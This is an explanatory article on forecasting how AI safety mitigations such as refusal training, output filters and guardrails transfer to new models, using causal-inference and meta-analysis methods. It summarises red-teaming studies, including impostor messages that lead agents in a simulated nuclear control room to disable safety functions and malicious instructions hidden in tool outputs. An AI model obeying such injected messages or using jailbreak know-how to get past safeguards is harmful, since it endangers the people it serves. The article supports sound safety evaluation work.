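# Predicting which safety mitigations will work on a new AI model from a few earlier evaluations

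## What is being predicted, and from what data?

A safety mitigation is a measure that a developer adds to an AI model, or to the product around it, so that the model does harmful things less often. Examples include refusal training, which teaches a chatbot to turn down requests for help with a chemical weapon, and filters that block a chatbot's dangerous answers. Developers and outside evaluators usually measure a mitigation's effect on only a few models. Someone then has to decide whether to use it on a new model, called the target model. They want to know how much the mitigation would lower the target model's harm rate, but all the evidence so far comes from other models.

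Results from earlier evaluations do not necessarily hold for a new model. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2025), in *Second Key Update*, a supplement to the International AI Safety Report, concluded that current mitigations vary in effectiveness across deployment contexts and that the field has few shared metrics for their real-world performance. Medicine has a similar problem, since a drug helps some patients more than others but a trial reports an average. Statisticians have developed methods for estimating effects that differ from case to case, and in principle these methods also apply to AI models.

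### The mitigations

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members develop the most capable models, describes several families of mitigation. Some limit what a model knows. Developers remove dangerous material from the training data or try to make a trained model unlearn it. Refusal training changes how the model responds, by fine-tuning it on examples of good refusals or rewarding it for responses that human or AI raters prefer. Detection methods monitor the model without changing it. A developer can prompt a second language model to classify inputs and outputs, train a dedicated classifier, or fit a linear probe, a simple classifier that takes the model's internal activations as input. Access controls restrict who may use the model and for what.

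Whether a mitigation is part of the model's weights matters more for prediction than finer distinctions between mitigations. An evaluator can measure the effect of a filter or a safety prompt by testing the same model with and without it. Measuring the effect of refusal training takes a second model that differs only in that training, because evaluators can't remove it from a finished model.

The most common drawback of mitigations is over-refusal, where the system refuses harmless requests such as ordinary medical questions. Mitigations can also require more computing. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports that the first version of Anthropic's jailbreak classifiers increased computing by 23% and refused 0.38% of production traffic, which limited its use. The paper's new system refuses 0.05% and needs a fortieth of the computing used by the classifier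 the researchers began with. A mitigation has to reduce harm enough to justify these drawbacks, so a prediction should estimate the size of the change in the harm rate as well as its direction.

### How evaluators measure a harm rate

The harm rate is the share of test cases in which the system does the harmful thing. An evaluator collects prompts that ask for something harmful, often rewrites them with a jailbreak (a trick for getting past the model's defences), and sends them to the system. A judge, usually another language model, then marks each response as harmful or not. When the test cases are attacks, evaluators call the harm rate the attack success rate.

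Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, stress that this number is only an estimate of a probability, which is well defined only once someone has specified which prompts count, under what conditions, and what makes a response a success for the attacker. Part of the error is sampling noise. A harm rate of 20% on 500 prompts has a standard error of √(0.2 × 0.8 / 500), or about 1.8 percentage points. Using more prompts reduces this sampling error but not the errors that concern Chouldechova and colleagues.

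Some studies count a prompt as broken if any one of many tries works, so their results depend on how many tries they allow. Chouldechova and colleagues critique a published comparison in which one attack got a single response per prompt and its rival got 392. If one try succeeds with probability p, then at least one of K tries succeeds with probability 1 − (1 − p)^K, so a prompt with a 1% chance per try is broken 98% of the time within 392 tries. Suppose a mitigation halves the chance per try, from 2% to 1%. An evaluator who allows one try sees the harm rate halve. An evaluator who allows 392 sees it go from 99.96% to about 98%, and would probably call the mitigation useless. Anyone who pools results from both evaluators will find a large difference between models that comes from the counting rules.

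The judge brings in another error. Write α for the true harm rate, TPR for the share of harmful responses that the judge catches, and FPR for the share of harmless responses that it wrongly marks as harmful. The expected measured rate is then

TPR × α + FPR × (1 − α).

Chouldechova and colleagues give an example in which two systems both have a true rate of 50% and the judge is 80% accurate on each. The expected measured rates are 46% and 60%, because the judge's mix of misses and false alarms differs between the two. They also describe a real case in which two different judges often misclassified one of Claude 2.1's ways of responding safely as harmful, which rarely happened with other models. A mitigation can cause the same problem on a single model if it changes how the answers read, since the judge's error rates may then change along with the harm.

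The predicted outcome can also be the cost of a successful attack instead of the harm rate. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), from the research group FAR.AI, scores safeguards by how much an attacker must spend to defeat them reliably. FAR.AI ran the same tests on four models. Breaking Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro cost less than $300 each, but the safeguards on Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol withstood the attacks. A dollar cost may well be closer to what a developer cares about, but most evaluations report rates.

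### When a prediction is worth having

A forecast is often unnecessary because the team can test the mitigation directly. The Frontier Model Forum describes prompted classifiers as relatively simple to set up, and a team that already has a test set can often switch on such a filter and measure the harm rate within hours. That measurement on the target model is better than a forecast from other models, which at most helps the team choose which filter to try first.

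Data filtering takes far more computation to test than to apply. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) removed text on dangerous biology from a training set, which took less than 1% of the computation used for training. To measure the effect, they had to train several models of 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, with and without the filter, each on 550 billion tokens. Those models are small by current standards. At the largest scale, developers make design decisions for models that they can train only once, according to *Validity Threats for Foundation Model Research* (König, Pawelczyk and colleagues, 2026). A developer who must choose the training data before that one run has to predict the filter's effect, whether with a statistical method or a hunch.

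Thorough testing also takes a lot of labour or computing power, even for a filter that takes an afternoon to install. Cunningham and colleagues drew on more than 1,700 hours of red-teaming, in which people try to break the system by hand. While testing its GPT-5.6 models, OpenAI used the equivalent of over 700,000 hours on an Nvidia A100 GPU to search automatically for jailbreaks that work across many requests. A quick benchmark and a long attack campaign measure different harm rates, and a decision about severe misuse depends on the rate from the long campaign. A forecast could help a developer decide where to send the red-teamers. Mitigations also take time to prepare, and the Frontier Model Forum notes that some organisations already use risk forecasts to plan when mitigations must be ready.

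### The causal question and its assumptions

What a mitigation would do to a model is a question of cause and effect. Frauen, Brockschmidt and colleagues (2026) argue in *Causal Methods for LLM Development and Evaluation* that many decisions in building language models raise such questions, from choosing training data to choosing which model should answer a query. Their notation uses a context X, a decision A and an outcome Y. For a mitigation, A is 1 if the model has it and 0 if not, Y is the harm rate, and X is the set of the model's recorded traits, such as its size, developer, release date and score on a capability test.

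Each model then has two potential outcomes: its harm rate with the mitigation, Y(1), and its harm rate without it, Y(0). The mitigation's effect on that model is Y(1) − Y(0), which is negative if the mitigation works. If a developer released a model with refusal training, we observe only Y(1). König and colleagues define the same quantity for a training recipe, meaning everything the developer controls in training, as the expected outcome under the changed recipe minus the expected outcome under the original. They use expectations because some random variation remains even when the recipe is fixed.

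A forecast for a new model cannot use that model's own effect, which nobody knows yet. It uses the average effect among models that resemble it, the conditional average treatment effect or CATE:

τ(x) = E[Y(1) − Y(0) | X = x].

An analyst observes only one outcome for each released model, so estimating τ(x) from the data requires assumptions, usually consistency, unconfoundedness and overlap.

Consistency means that the treatment is the same each time, so that a model recorded as having the mitigation shows the Y(1) in question. This assumption is easily violated. "Output filter" may refer to a keyword list or to a large trained classifier. A linear probe generally needs retraining for each new model version, so the probe on the target model will not be the one that evaluators tested before. Records of the models can also mislead. *What Wins a Vote?* (2026), a study of a French site where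 users compare chatbots, warns that the same public model name can hide different system prompts, provider settings and surrounding software. Developers also introduce several mitigations at once. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra describes new robustness training, an adjustable refusal boundary for high-risk users, changes to the pre-training data and wider monitoring, all in one release. Astra resists jailbreaks better than its predecessor, but that comparison measures the combined effect of all the changes.

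Unconfoundedness means that, among models with the same recorded traits, whether a model gets the mitigation is unrelated to its potential outcomes. A confounder violates this assumption by influencing both the choice of mitigation and the harm rate. König and colleagues, who call the assumption exchangeability, give calendar time as a prominent example. Newer model families differ from older ones in both architecture and training data, so a plain comparison attributes some of the data's effect to the architecture. Capability may also be a confounder, because crossing a capability threshold triggers extra mitigations under the safety frameworks of the Frontier Model Forum's members.

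Overlap means that every kind of model has some chance of appearing with the mitigation and some chance of appearing without it, so the propensity e(x) = P(A = 1 | X = x) lies strictly between 0 and 1. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes adversarial training, in which developers attack their own model and train it to resist, as almost ubiquitous on state-of-the-art models. There are therefore hardly any current leading models on which to observe Y(0), the outcome without that mitigation. Production systems have seldom used methods based on interpreting a model's internals, so for those methods Y(1), the outcome with the mitigation, is rarely observed.

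If all three hold, the rest is short. By consistency, the average harm rate of mitigated models with traits x is the average of Y(1) among those models. By unconfoundedness, it is also the average of Y(1) among all models with traits x. The same two steps on the unmitigated models give the average of Y(0), and overlap guarantees that both groups exist. Hence

τ(x) = E[Y | A = 1, X = x] − E[Y | A = 0, X = x],

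and everything on the right is observable. Frauen and colleagues call this identifiability and keep it apart from estimation, the problem of getting a precise answer from finite data. More data helps only with estimation. If the sole measure of quality is a judge that favours long responses, they point out, then scoring more responses gives a more precise version of the wrong number.

Forecasting for a new model requires one more assumption, which is that τ(x) among the models already studied also holds for the new one. König and colleagues classify this as a question of external validity, and it is a real worry because each generation of models differs from the last in ways that nobody recorded.

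### Models as cases and prompts as cases

One way to organise the data is to treat each model as a single case, with one harm rate and one row of traits. This is the observational approach in König and colleagues' scheme, where every training run is a single observation. The sample is small because few organisations train large models. Many traits are also missing, since developers routinely keep even the parameter counts of proprietary models secret and often leave the training data of open ones undescribed. Nor are the rows independent, as *What Wins a Vote?* points out for related model variants. Twenty models from four families therefore hold less information than twenty unrelated models would. The most serious problem is that developers decided which models got the mitigation.

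The other way is to study one model and treat each prompt as a case. A conditional effect then describes how the mitigation's effect differs between kinds of prompt, such as chemistry questions and requests for malware. If the evaluator runs every prompt with and without the mitigation, developers' choices can't confound the comparison, because both sides use the same model and prompts.

*SafeStart* (2026) provides an example of such data, although it tested a way to save computation, not a mitigation. Mixture-of-experts models activate only some of their sub-networks, called experts, for each piece of text, and activating fewer saves computation. The study sent the same harmful prompts to a model with its original eight active experts and with fewer. With four, the attack success rate rose from 1.27% to 2.54%. Eight responses changed from safe to harmful and two from harmful to safe, a difference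 that was not statistically significant in a paired test (p = 0.109). With two experts, the rate reached 31.57%, with 147 responses changing from safe to harmful and four from harmful to safe. When the unchanged model was rerun, one response changed in each direction, which gives an indication of how much the results vary between identical runs.

Running the same prompts twice removes confounding but doesn't reduce measurement error, and the size of the rise with two experts depends on the judge. The rise was 30.3 points when the classifier Llama Guard 3 judged the responses and 1.48 points when the HarmBench classifier did. *SafeStart* counts 67 of the 147 new "harmful" responses as degenerate output.

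Deliberately testing prompts under both conditions protects against confounding. Prompt-level data can easily lose that protection if a policy decides which prompt goes where. Frauen and colleagues describe a router, a program that sends each user query to one of several models. If the router sends the hard queries to the larger model, the logs may show the larger model doing worse because its queries were harder.

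Testing a mitigation with ten thousand prompts on one model measures its effect there very precisely, but still provides evidence about only one model. Predicting the effect on the next model requires data from several models, ideally each tested with and without the mitigation.

### An invented example, and the choice of scale

Suppose there are twenty models of two types and one output filter. All the numbers are invented.

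| Type | Models | Harm rate without filter | Harm rate with filter | Effect in points | Ratio | Models carrying the filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 20% | 10% | −10 | 0.5 | 8 |
| B | 10 | 40% | 20% | −20 | 0.5 | 2 |

The true average effect over the twenty models is −15 points. An analyst with only the released models sees eight filtered A models at 10%, two unfiltered A models at 20%, two filtered B models at 20% and eight unfiltered B models at 40%. The propensity to be filtered is 0.8 for type A and 0.2 for type B, so overlap holds. But developers mostly filtered the less harmful type, so a raw comparison of filtered and unfiltered models would exaggerate the filter's effect.

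That bias aside, the filter halves the harm rate for both types, but the drop in percentage points is twice as large for type B. Whether the filter's effect varies between models therefore depends on whether it is measured as a ratio or in points.

Medical statisticians know that whether an effect is the same across groups depends on the scale used to measure it. *Risk ratio, odds ratio, risk difference* (Colnet, Josse and colleagues, 2023) compares the common scales using data on blood-pressure drugs and stroke. Treated patients had 0.6 times the risk of a stroke, both in the group where 15 in 1,000 would otherwise have had one and in the group where 2 in 10 would have. The drugs therefore lowered the risk by 0.6 percentage points in the first group and 8 in the second. In the invented example, the odds of a harmful response fall to 0.44 times their former level for type A and 0.38 times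 for type B. The rate of safe responses rises by a factor of 1.13 for A and 1.33 for B, so the ratio of rates is the same for both types only when one counts harmful responses.

The forecast depends on whether we subtract the average effect or halve the harm rate. If a target model has an unfiltered harm rate of 60%, subtracting the average effect of 15 points gives 45%, while halving gives 30%. If the unfiltered rate is 4%, subtracting gives minus 11%, which is impossible, while halving gives 2%.

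It is better to choose a scale based on how the mitigation works than on which scale makes the effects look most alike. *On the homogeneity of measures for binary associations* (2022) argues against choosing by apparent similarity, and the advice seems right for mitigations, where a handful of noisy harm rates can look uniform on almost any scale. If a filter stops half of all harmful responses no matter which model wrote them, and never makes a safe response harmful, the ratio of the harm rate with the filter to the rate without it must be constant across models. Colnet and colleagues arrive at the risk ratio for beneficial treatments by a similar route, from a model of yes-or-no outcomes inspired by Russian roulette. With refusal training, the ratio may vary, because the training changes the model itself and might remove nearly all the harm from one model and little from another.

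Judge errors can also make a constant ratio look different across types. Suppose the judge in the invented example catches 90% of harmful responses and wrongly flags 5% of harmless ones, both with and without the filter. The measured harm rate for type A is then 22% unfiltered and 13.5% filtered, a ratio of 0.61. For type B it is 39% and 22%, a ratio of 0.56. The filter appears to work slightly better on B only because false alarms make up a larger share of a low measured rate than of a high one. The judge's errors also shrink the differences, to −8.5 and −17 percentage points, but they multiply both by the same factor, TPR − FPR = 0.85.

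Measuring effects in percentage points has other advantages. The overall effect is the average of the group effects, weighted by group size, which is how −10 and −20 give −15 here. Points also translate directly into harm avoided. Per 1,000 attacks, the filter prevents 100 harmful responses on an A model and 200 on a B model. A developer needs that figure to weigh the filter against its over-refusals, even if the forecast uses ratios. Converting a ratio into points requires the target model's harm rate without the mitigation. The developer can measure that rate for a filter by testing the model without it, but has to predict it for data filtering, which is chosen before the model exists.

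## How much does a mitigation's effect vary from model to model?

Several studies from 2026 tested the same mitigation on a handful of models, and its effect on the harm rate usually differed between models by more than sampling noise can explain. The between-model spread is the standard deviation of a mitigation's true effect across models. If it were zero, an evaluator could measure the effect on one model and reuse the result for the others. When it is large, results from other models are a poor guide to the target model, however carefully evaluators measured them.

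### Guardrails around the model

*NRT-Bench* (Lee, Choi and colleagues, 2026) simulates the control room of a nuclear power plant. Five AI agents running on the same language model operate the plant while an attacker sends them messages over up to ten turns, for instance posing as the plant manager. An attack succeeds if the plant loses one of six critical safety functions, such as removing heat from the reactor core. The simulator determines this from the state of the plant, so judge errors don't affect the harm rate. The mitigation is a stack of ten guardrails, including a check on the sender's signature and a rule that two agents must agree on high-impact actions.

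The researchers tested the stack on GPT-5.4-mini and Claude Haiku 4.5, in normal operation and during a coolant leak. They ran each condition with and without the safety adviser, one of the five agents.

| Setting | GPT-5.4-mini: attack success without → with guardrails | Change in points | Claude Haiku 4.5: attack success without → with guardrails | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal, adviser | 18.1% → 1.4% | −16.7 | 33.3% → 43.1% | +9.8 |
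| Normal, no adviser | 26.4% → 20.8% | −5.6 | 38.2% → 33.3% | −4.9 |
| Leak, adviser | 40.3% → 29.2% | −11.1 | 33.3% → 33.3% | 0.0 |
| Leak, no adviser | 23.6% → 29.2% | +5.6 | 40.8% → 44.4% | +3.6 |
| All settings | 27.1% → 20.2% | −6.9 | 36.4% → 38.5% | +2.1 |

(The paper's text assigns the 11.1-point drop to the leak without an adviser, but the rates in its table place it in the setting with one.)

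Lee and colleagues conclude that the same guardrails can help one model and hurt another. Their data are better evidence that the size of the effect varies than that its direction changes. Each rate in the first row comes from 72 attack sessions. If those sessions were independent, the standard error would be √(0.181 × 0.819 / 72 + 0.014 × 0.986 / 72), or 4.7 points, for the drop on GPT-5.4-mini and 8.1 points for the rise on Haiku. The two effects differ by 26.5 points, which is about 2.8 standard errors. But the rise on Haiku is only 1.2 standard errors from zero, and chance would produce a change that large more than a fifth of the time even if the guardrails did nothing.

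Even the figure of 2.8 standard errors overstates the evidence, because it comes from the setting with the largest contrast. Averaged over all four settings, the two effects differ by 9 points, or 1.7 standard errors of about 5.4 points each. The sessions also aren't independent, since each cell contains 36 attack strategies tried twice. If both tries of a strategy always ended the same way, 72 sessions would give only as much information as 36, and the 2.8 would fall to 2.0. The researchers used one random seed per model and advise repeating the largest results with more seeds.

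The attacker also wrote new messages for each model, so a model's harm rate depends partly on the attacker's luck. To remove this effect, Lee and colleagues replayed 149 recorded attacks against both models and two others, Gemma 4 and Qwen3.5. In the replay, Haiku had the lowest attack success rate of the four, at 8.7%, compared with 11.4% for GPT-5.4-mini. In the original runs, Haiku had done worse than GPT-5.4-mini, at 37.5% compared with 23.7%. The replay is too limited to show whether the guardrails hurt Haiku, because it has only 12 to 30 attacks in each setting it covers and none with guardrails and an adviser in normal operation.

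The replay does show that one model's failures reveal little about another's. Fifty of the 149 attacks broke at least one of the four models, and none broke all four. This is roughly what chance would give, although the paper calls the failures nearly disjoint. If the four models failed independently at the observed rates, about 55 attacks would break at least one of them, and almost certainly none would break all four.

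The adviser may explain part of the variation in the guardrails' effect. With the adviser, the effects on the two models differ by 26.5 points in normal operation and 11.1 points during the leak, compared with no more than two points in either condition without it. The adviser runs on the same model as the agents it advises, and in the logs the Haiku adviser approved many requests from impostors that the GPT-5.4-mini adviser vetoed. The two models therefore received different protection under the same configuration name, which violates the consistency assumption.

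*Guardian Agent Bench* (Naik, Xu and colleagues, 2026) avoided this problem by running its guardrails on Claude Sonnet 4.5, whichever model they protected. The guardrails check each tool call (an agent's request to run an outside program, such as a calendar search) and can block it or send it back for correction. The paper tested six models on 580 tasks, such as handling email and customer orders. Its score is the share of tasks done correctly, not a harm rate. Only 182 of the tasks contain a planted problem, such as malicious instructions hidden in a tool's output.

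The guardrails raised every model's score, by between 2.8 points (GPT-5.2 Pro) and 7.7 points (DeepSeek-V3.2). Some of that variation probably reflects real differences between the models. On Claude Opus 4.5, the guardrails fixed 30 of the 151 tasks the model had failed and made it fail 2 of the 429 it had passed. Those 32 changes imply a standard error of about one point for the gain. If the other gains are about as precise, six models with identical true gains would show a range of about 2.5 points from noise alone, roughly half the observed range. The models also differ in the share of failures the guardrails eliminated, which was about a tenth for GPT-5.2 Pro and a fifth for DeepSeek-V3.2.

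Sonnet 4.5 also generated the tasks and judged the results. The guardrails may therefore have steered agents towards actions that this particular judge rates highly, which would inflate the gains.

### Mitigations that work through the model itself

Naik and colleagues compared the guardrails with safety instructions in the system prompt, which help only if the model follows them. The instructions added 5.5 points on DeepSeek-V3.2 but only 0.4 on Claude Opus 4.5 and 0.3 on Gemini 3 Pro, and they lowered GPT-5.2 Pro's result by 0.3 points. An evaluator who had tried the instructions only on DeepSeek would have badly overestimated their effect on the other three models. But the instructions' range of 5.8 points is not much wider than the guardrails' 4.9. In this study, the guardrails stand out more for their higher average gain than for their consistency across models.

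Defences for reasoning models, which write out a chain of thought before they answer, have varied far more in their effects. Ri, Panigrahi and Arora (2026), in *Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?*, tested nine of them on four open-weight models, with 2,500 harmful prompts and 2,885 harmless ones. Three of the nine intervene during the chain of thought. SafePath-ZS starts it with a five-word safety reminder. PSR pauses generation every 32 tokens to ask the model whether its text is harmful, and discards the latest chunk if the answer is yes. SafeRemind inserts a reminder when the model's uncertainty about its next words suddenly drops.

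The other six defences fine-tune the model. For example, STAR-1 trains it on 1,000 examples of reasoning about safety, and RAPO uses reinforcement learning to reward it for matching the amount of safety reasoning to the risk of the request. The researchers kept each defence's original data, recipe and optimiser settings the same across models as far as they could, and mainly adapted the text format.

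The table gives results for five of the nine defences. In each cell, the first number is for attack success and the second is for over-refusal. The top row gives rates in per cent, rounded to whole numbers, and the other rows give changes in points. The last column gives the standard deviation of the four changes in attack success.

| Defence | Qwen3-8B | Olmo-3-7B-Think | Phi-4-Reasoning | GPT-OSS-20B | Standard deviation |
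|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (rates) | 87 / 6 | 71 / 21 | 47 / 39 | 27 / 45 | |
| PSR | 0.0 / +0.1 | −32.6 / +22.3 | −14.6 / +32.1 | +3.3 / −2.2 | 16 |
| SafeRemind | −6.1 / +5.0 | −38.1 / +23.7 | −14.0 / +31.9 | −5.2 / +4.3 | 15 |
| SafePath-ZS | −18.7 / +7.5 | −39.9 / +27.9 | −15.4 / +33.4 | −4.0 / +3.9 | 15 |
| STAR-1 | −45.9 / +39.5 | −31.4 / +28.6 | −11.5 / +6.8 | +45.2 / −30.1 | 40 |
| RAPO | −52.2 / +29.0 | −52.9 / +28.7 | +8.1 / +14.9 | +17.5 / +22.6 | 38 |

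Here the effect clearly changes sign between models. STAR-1 roughly halved the attack success rate on Qwen3-8B but raised it from 26.5% to 71.7% on GPT-OSS-20B, an increase with a standard error of little more than one point. The effect isn't constant as a ratio either, since the rate with STAR-1 ranges from 0.47 to 2.7 times the rate without it. Sampling noise contributes almost nothing to the standard deviations in the last column, but variation between training runs may contribute some, because Ri and colleagues report only one trained model for each combination of recipe and starting model.

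One possible explanation for the failure on GPT-OSS-20B is that fine-tuning overwrote the model's existing safety training. STAR-1 and a related method, SafeKey, train on reasoning from outside the model, and each raised attack success by about 45 points. Two methods that train on the model's own reasoning did not raise it: ThinkSafe lowered it by 7.7 points and STAIR by 0.1. This pattern fits the explanation, but it comes from only four methods and one model.

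A mitigation's effect on over-refusal also varies between models. With STAR-1, over-refusal moved in the opposite direction to attack success on all four models, which suggests that the training mostly changed how readily a model refuses any request. For each point of harm it removed, SafeRemind increased over-refusal by about 0.6 points on Olmo and about 2.3 points on Phi. A developer could therefore predict the drop in harm correctly and still choose a defence that makes the model too unhelpful to release.

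Results from one defence may help predict the results of another of the same kind. All three defences that intervene during thinking had their largest effect on Olmo, and none had much effect on GPT-OSS-20B. But these results don't predict how well fine-tuning will work. PSR did nothing for Qwen3-8B, while STAR-1 and RAPO reduced harm on the same model by about 50 points.

How much a mitigation can reduce unsafe output also depends on how often the model produced it before. *SEDATE* (2026) describes an intervention on neurons that a model uses across several languages. The intervention lowered the rate of unsafe output on every model tested, by more than 50 points on some base models, which have had no safety training. Among models tuned to follow instructions, the rate fell by 40 points for a Mistral model in English, but by at most 14.6 points in any language for a Llama model. Part of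 this variation may come from measuring in percentage points, since a model that produces unsafe text 15% of the time can't improve by 40 points. *SEDATE* used the classifier Llama Guard 3 to judge the outputs. In *SafeStart*, the change measured with that classifier was far larger than the change measured with another judge.

### Separating the spread from noise

Medical researchers who combine trials face the same mixture of real differences and noise, and they usually handle it with a random-effects model. Higgins, Thompson and Spiegelhalter (2009), in *A re-evaluation of random-effects meta-analysis*, set out its assumptions. Applied to mitigations, it has two levels. Model i has a true effect θᵢ, and the evaluator's measurement yᵢ differs from it by sampling noise with standard error σᵢ:

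yᵢ = θᵢ + noise, with noise ~ N(0, σᵢ²)

θᵢ ~ N(μ, τ²).

Here μ is the average effect over all models of this kind, and τ is the between-model spread. The measured effects vary more than the true ones because their expected variance is τ² plus the average of the σᵢ². An analyst can therefore estimate τ² by subtracting that average from the measured variance. In *NRT-Bench*, the two models' average effects of −6.9 and +2.1 points have a variance of 40.5, of which sampling noise accounts for about 14. That leaves about 26 for τ², so τ is about 5 points. An estimate from two models is very unreliable, and this one doesn't account for chance variation in the attacker's success.

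The statistical model assumes that the true effects are exchangeable. Higgins and colleagues explain this as a judgement that the effects may differ, but that nobody can say beforehand which will be larger. The assumption doesn't require the AI models to be a random sample, and they aren't one, because developers design each new model in response to problems with the last. Exchangeability fails if the analyst knows something relevant about the target model. For example, someone who suspects that STAR-1 harms models that already have strong safety training shouldn't treat the next such model as interchangeable with Qwen3-8B.

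The size of τ determines how much one model's result should influence the estimate for another. *Empirical prior distributions for treatment-by-subgroup interaction heterogeneity in random-effects meta-analysis* (2026) describes the two extremes. If τ is zero, all models share one effect and the analyst should average everything, which is complete pooling. If τ is infinite, the models have nothing to do with each other and each result stands alone. Partial pooling lies in between. When μ and τ are known, the best estimate for model i is

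λᵢμ + (1 − λᵢ)yᵢ, where λᵢ = σᵢ² / (σᵢ² + τ²).

A noisy measurement has a large λᵢ, so the formula pulls it strongly towards the average.

Partial pooling can change conclusions. *Knowing When to Stop* (2026), a paper on language-model evaluation, applies it to nine estimates of one effect. Analysed separately, six supported the hypothesis of no effect and three were inconclusive. After pooling, all nine supported it. The added certainty comes from assuming that the nine effects are similar, so pooling makes a real exception harder to see. In *Study specific prediction intervals for random‐effects meta‐analysis*, van Aert, Schmid and colleagues (2021) found in simulations that the intervals around partially pooled estimates contain the true effect far too rarely when the spread of effects is small but not negligible.

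Analysts can use the same two-level structure within a single AI system, with prompts in place of models. In *Few Trials, Many Metrics*, Tironi, Maia Polo and Mesquita (2026) let the chance of success vary between questions according to a mixture of Beta distributions, which, unlike a normal distribution, stay between 0 and 1. From five tries on each of 3,600 science questions, they estimated measures of repeated success over 60 tries with an average error of 1.4 points, compared with 13.7 points when they plugged in the raw success rates. They tested only reasoning benchmarks, but an evaluator who can run only five tries per attack has the same problem when estimating what a persistent attacker would achieve.

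### Predicting the effect on the next model

Studies usually report the average effect with a confidence interval. A developer with a new model needs a prediction interval, which is a range for the true effect on that one model. Higgins and colleagues propose

μ̂ ± t × √(τ̂² + SE(μ̂)²),

where μ̂ and τ̂ are the estimated average and spread, SE(μ̂) is the standard error of the average, and t is a critical value from Student's t-distribution.

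Suppose evaluators measure a mitigation on five models, precisely enough to ignore sampling noise, and find effects of −4, −4, −12, −20 and −20 points. The effects average −12 points, with a standard deviation of 8. The standard error of the average is 8/√5, or 3.6 points, so the forecast for a sixth model has a standard error of √(8² + 3.6²), or 8.8 points. With four degrees of freedom, t is 2.78, so the 95% prediction interval runs from about −36 to +12 points.

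The mitigation helped all five models, yet the prediction interval for a sixth includes a considerable increase in harm. On the same assumptions, there is a 12% chance that the mitigation would make the sixth model worse. The confidence interval for the average effect, −22 to −2 points, excludes zero and would make a developer too confident that the sixth model will benefit. The same thing happens with real trials. Mátrai, Kói and colleagues (2026) reanalysed seven trials of the antidepressant vortioxetine in *Assessing the properties of the prediction interval in random-effects meta-analysis*. On average, the drug lowered depression scores by 3.57 points more than a placebo, with a confidence interval from 2.17 to 4.97. The widest of their prediction intervals for a similar new trial ran from an 8.1-point benefit to a 0.94-point harm.

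Four degrees of freedom, one fewer than the number of models, is correct here because we treated the five effects as known exactly. When the effects are noisy estimates, Higgins and colleagues subtract two from the number of models instead of one. This leaves three degrees of freedom and widens the interval to about −40 to +16. They call this a compromise, and Mátrai and colleagues say it has no convincing theoretical basis.

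Testing more models can narrow the interval only to a limit. With twenty models and the same average and spread, it would still run from −29 to +5 points. With unlimited models it would run from −28 to +4, because the remaining uncertainty comes from real differences between models.

With only five models, the estimate of the spread is very uncertain. A standard deviation of 8 points from five values is compatible with a true spread between about 5 and 23 points. Mátrai and colleagues simulated several kinds of prediction interval. The most reliable kind covered close to 95% of true effects on average, even with few studies. But with five studies and large real variation, 60% of those intervals covered more than 99% of the true effects, while a few covered only 20% to 60%. A developer with a single interval can't tell whether it is one of those with low coverage.

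The formula gives wide prediction intervals for the reasoning-model defences. With SafePath-ZS, the four effects average −19.5 points, and the prediction interval for a fifth model, with three degrees of freedom, runs from about −73 to +34. With STAR-1 it runs from −153 to +131, which is wider than the range of possible effects. The four STAR-1 results are therefore almost useless for predicting the effect on a fifth model unless the analyst knows more about that model. RAPO's effects also look far from normally distributed. Two are near −50 and two are positive, so none is close to the average of −20.

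Higgins and colleagues split each study's effect into the true effect and a bias from how the study was done. When an analyst pools results from several evaluators, the estimated spread includes variation in both. For mitigations, the bias could come from different judges or numbers of tries per prompt. If the true effects have a spread of 8 points and the biases an independent spread of 6, the estimated spread will be 10. The prediction interval will then be too wide for the true effect, and it will also have the wrong centre if the biases don't average out to zero.

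### Adding a small test on the target model

A few measurements on the target model can greatly improve the forecast. Suppose the developer in the invented example tests the sixth model on 50 prompts without the mitigation and another 50 with it, and finds harm rates of 30% and 15%. The direct estimate of the mitigation's effect is −15 points, with a standard error of √(0.3 × 0.7 / 50 + 0.15 × 0.85 / 50), or 8.2 points. This is slightly more precise than the forecast from the other five models, whose standard error is 8.8 points.

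Partial pooling weights the direct estimate and the forecast in proportion to their precision, the inverse of the squared standard error. The direct estimate gets a weight of 8.8² / (8.8² + 8.2²), or 53%, and the forecast gets 47%. The combined estimate is −13.6 points with a standard error of 6.0. If we treat the spread between models as known, the 95% interval is about −25 to −2 points, which excludes zero, unlike the interval from either source alone. But the spread is estimated from only five models, and an interval that accounts for this uncertainty is wider and may well include zero.

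With 500 prompts on each side, the direct estimate would get 92% of the weight, and the other models would get the remaining 8%. If the mitigation is an output filter that only blocks responses, the developer can instead score the same 50 responses before and after filtering. With the same harm rates, this lowers the standard error from 8.2 to about 5.0 points and gives the direct estimate three quarters of the weight.

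For refusal training or data filtering, even a small test requires training another version of the model. A developer who can't afford that has only the results from other models, and can narrow the forecast only if recorded traits of those models explain some of the variation in the mitigation's effect.

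## How do treatment-effect estimators use what is known about each model?

A forecast should account for whether a mitigation worked better on earlier models that resemble the target model in size, maker or test scores. Statisticians do this with meta-learners, which turn an ordinary prediction method, called the base learner, into an estimator of the conditional effect τ(x), the average effect on models with traits x. The base learner can be anything from linear regression to a random forest, which averages many decision trees that each split the data on one trait at a time.

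The best-known methods are called S, T, X, R and DR. All five assume that the recorded traits are enough for unconfoundedness. They use up to four quantities, which the analyst must estimate. Among models with traits x, μ₁(x) is the average harm rate of those with the mitigation, μ₀(x) is the average for those without it, m(x) is the average for all of them, and e(x) is their propensity to have the mitigation. A hat, as in μ̂₁(x), marks an estimate.

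In the invented example of twenty models, ten are type A and ten are type B. Without the filter, the harm rate is 20% for type A and 40% for type B, and the filter halves both rates. Eight of the A models and two of the B models have the filter. Suppose the analyst has recorded each model's type.

### The S-learner and the T-learner

For the S-learner ("S" for single), the analyst fits one prediction model to all the data, with the mitigation as one more input beside the traits. The estimated effect is the prediction with the mitigation switched on minus the prediction with it switched off:

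τ̂(x) = μ̂(x, 1) − μ̂(x, 0).

The S-learner pools all the data in one fit, which makes good use of scarce data. Künzel, Sekhon and colleagues (2019) found in *Meta-learners for Estimating Heterogeneous Treatment Effects using Machine Learning* that it did very well in simulations where the treatment had no effect.

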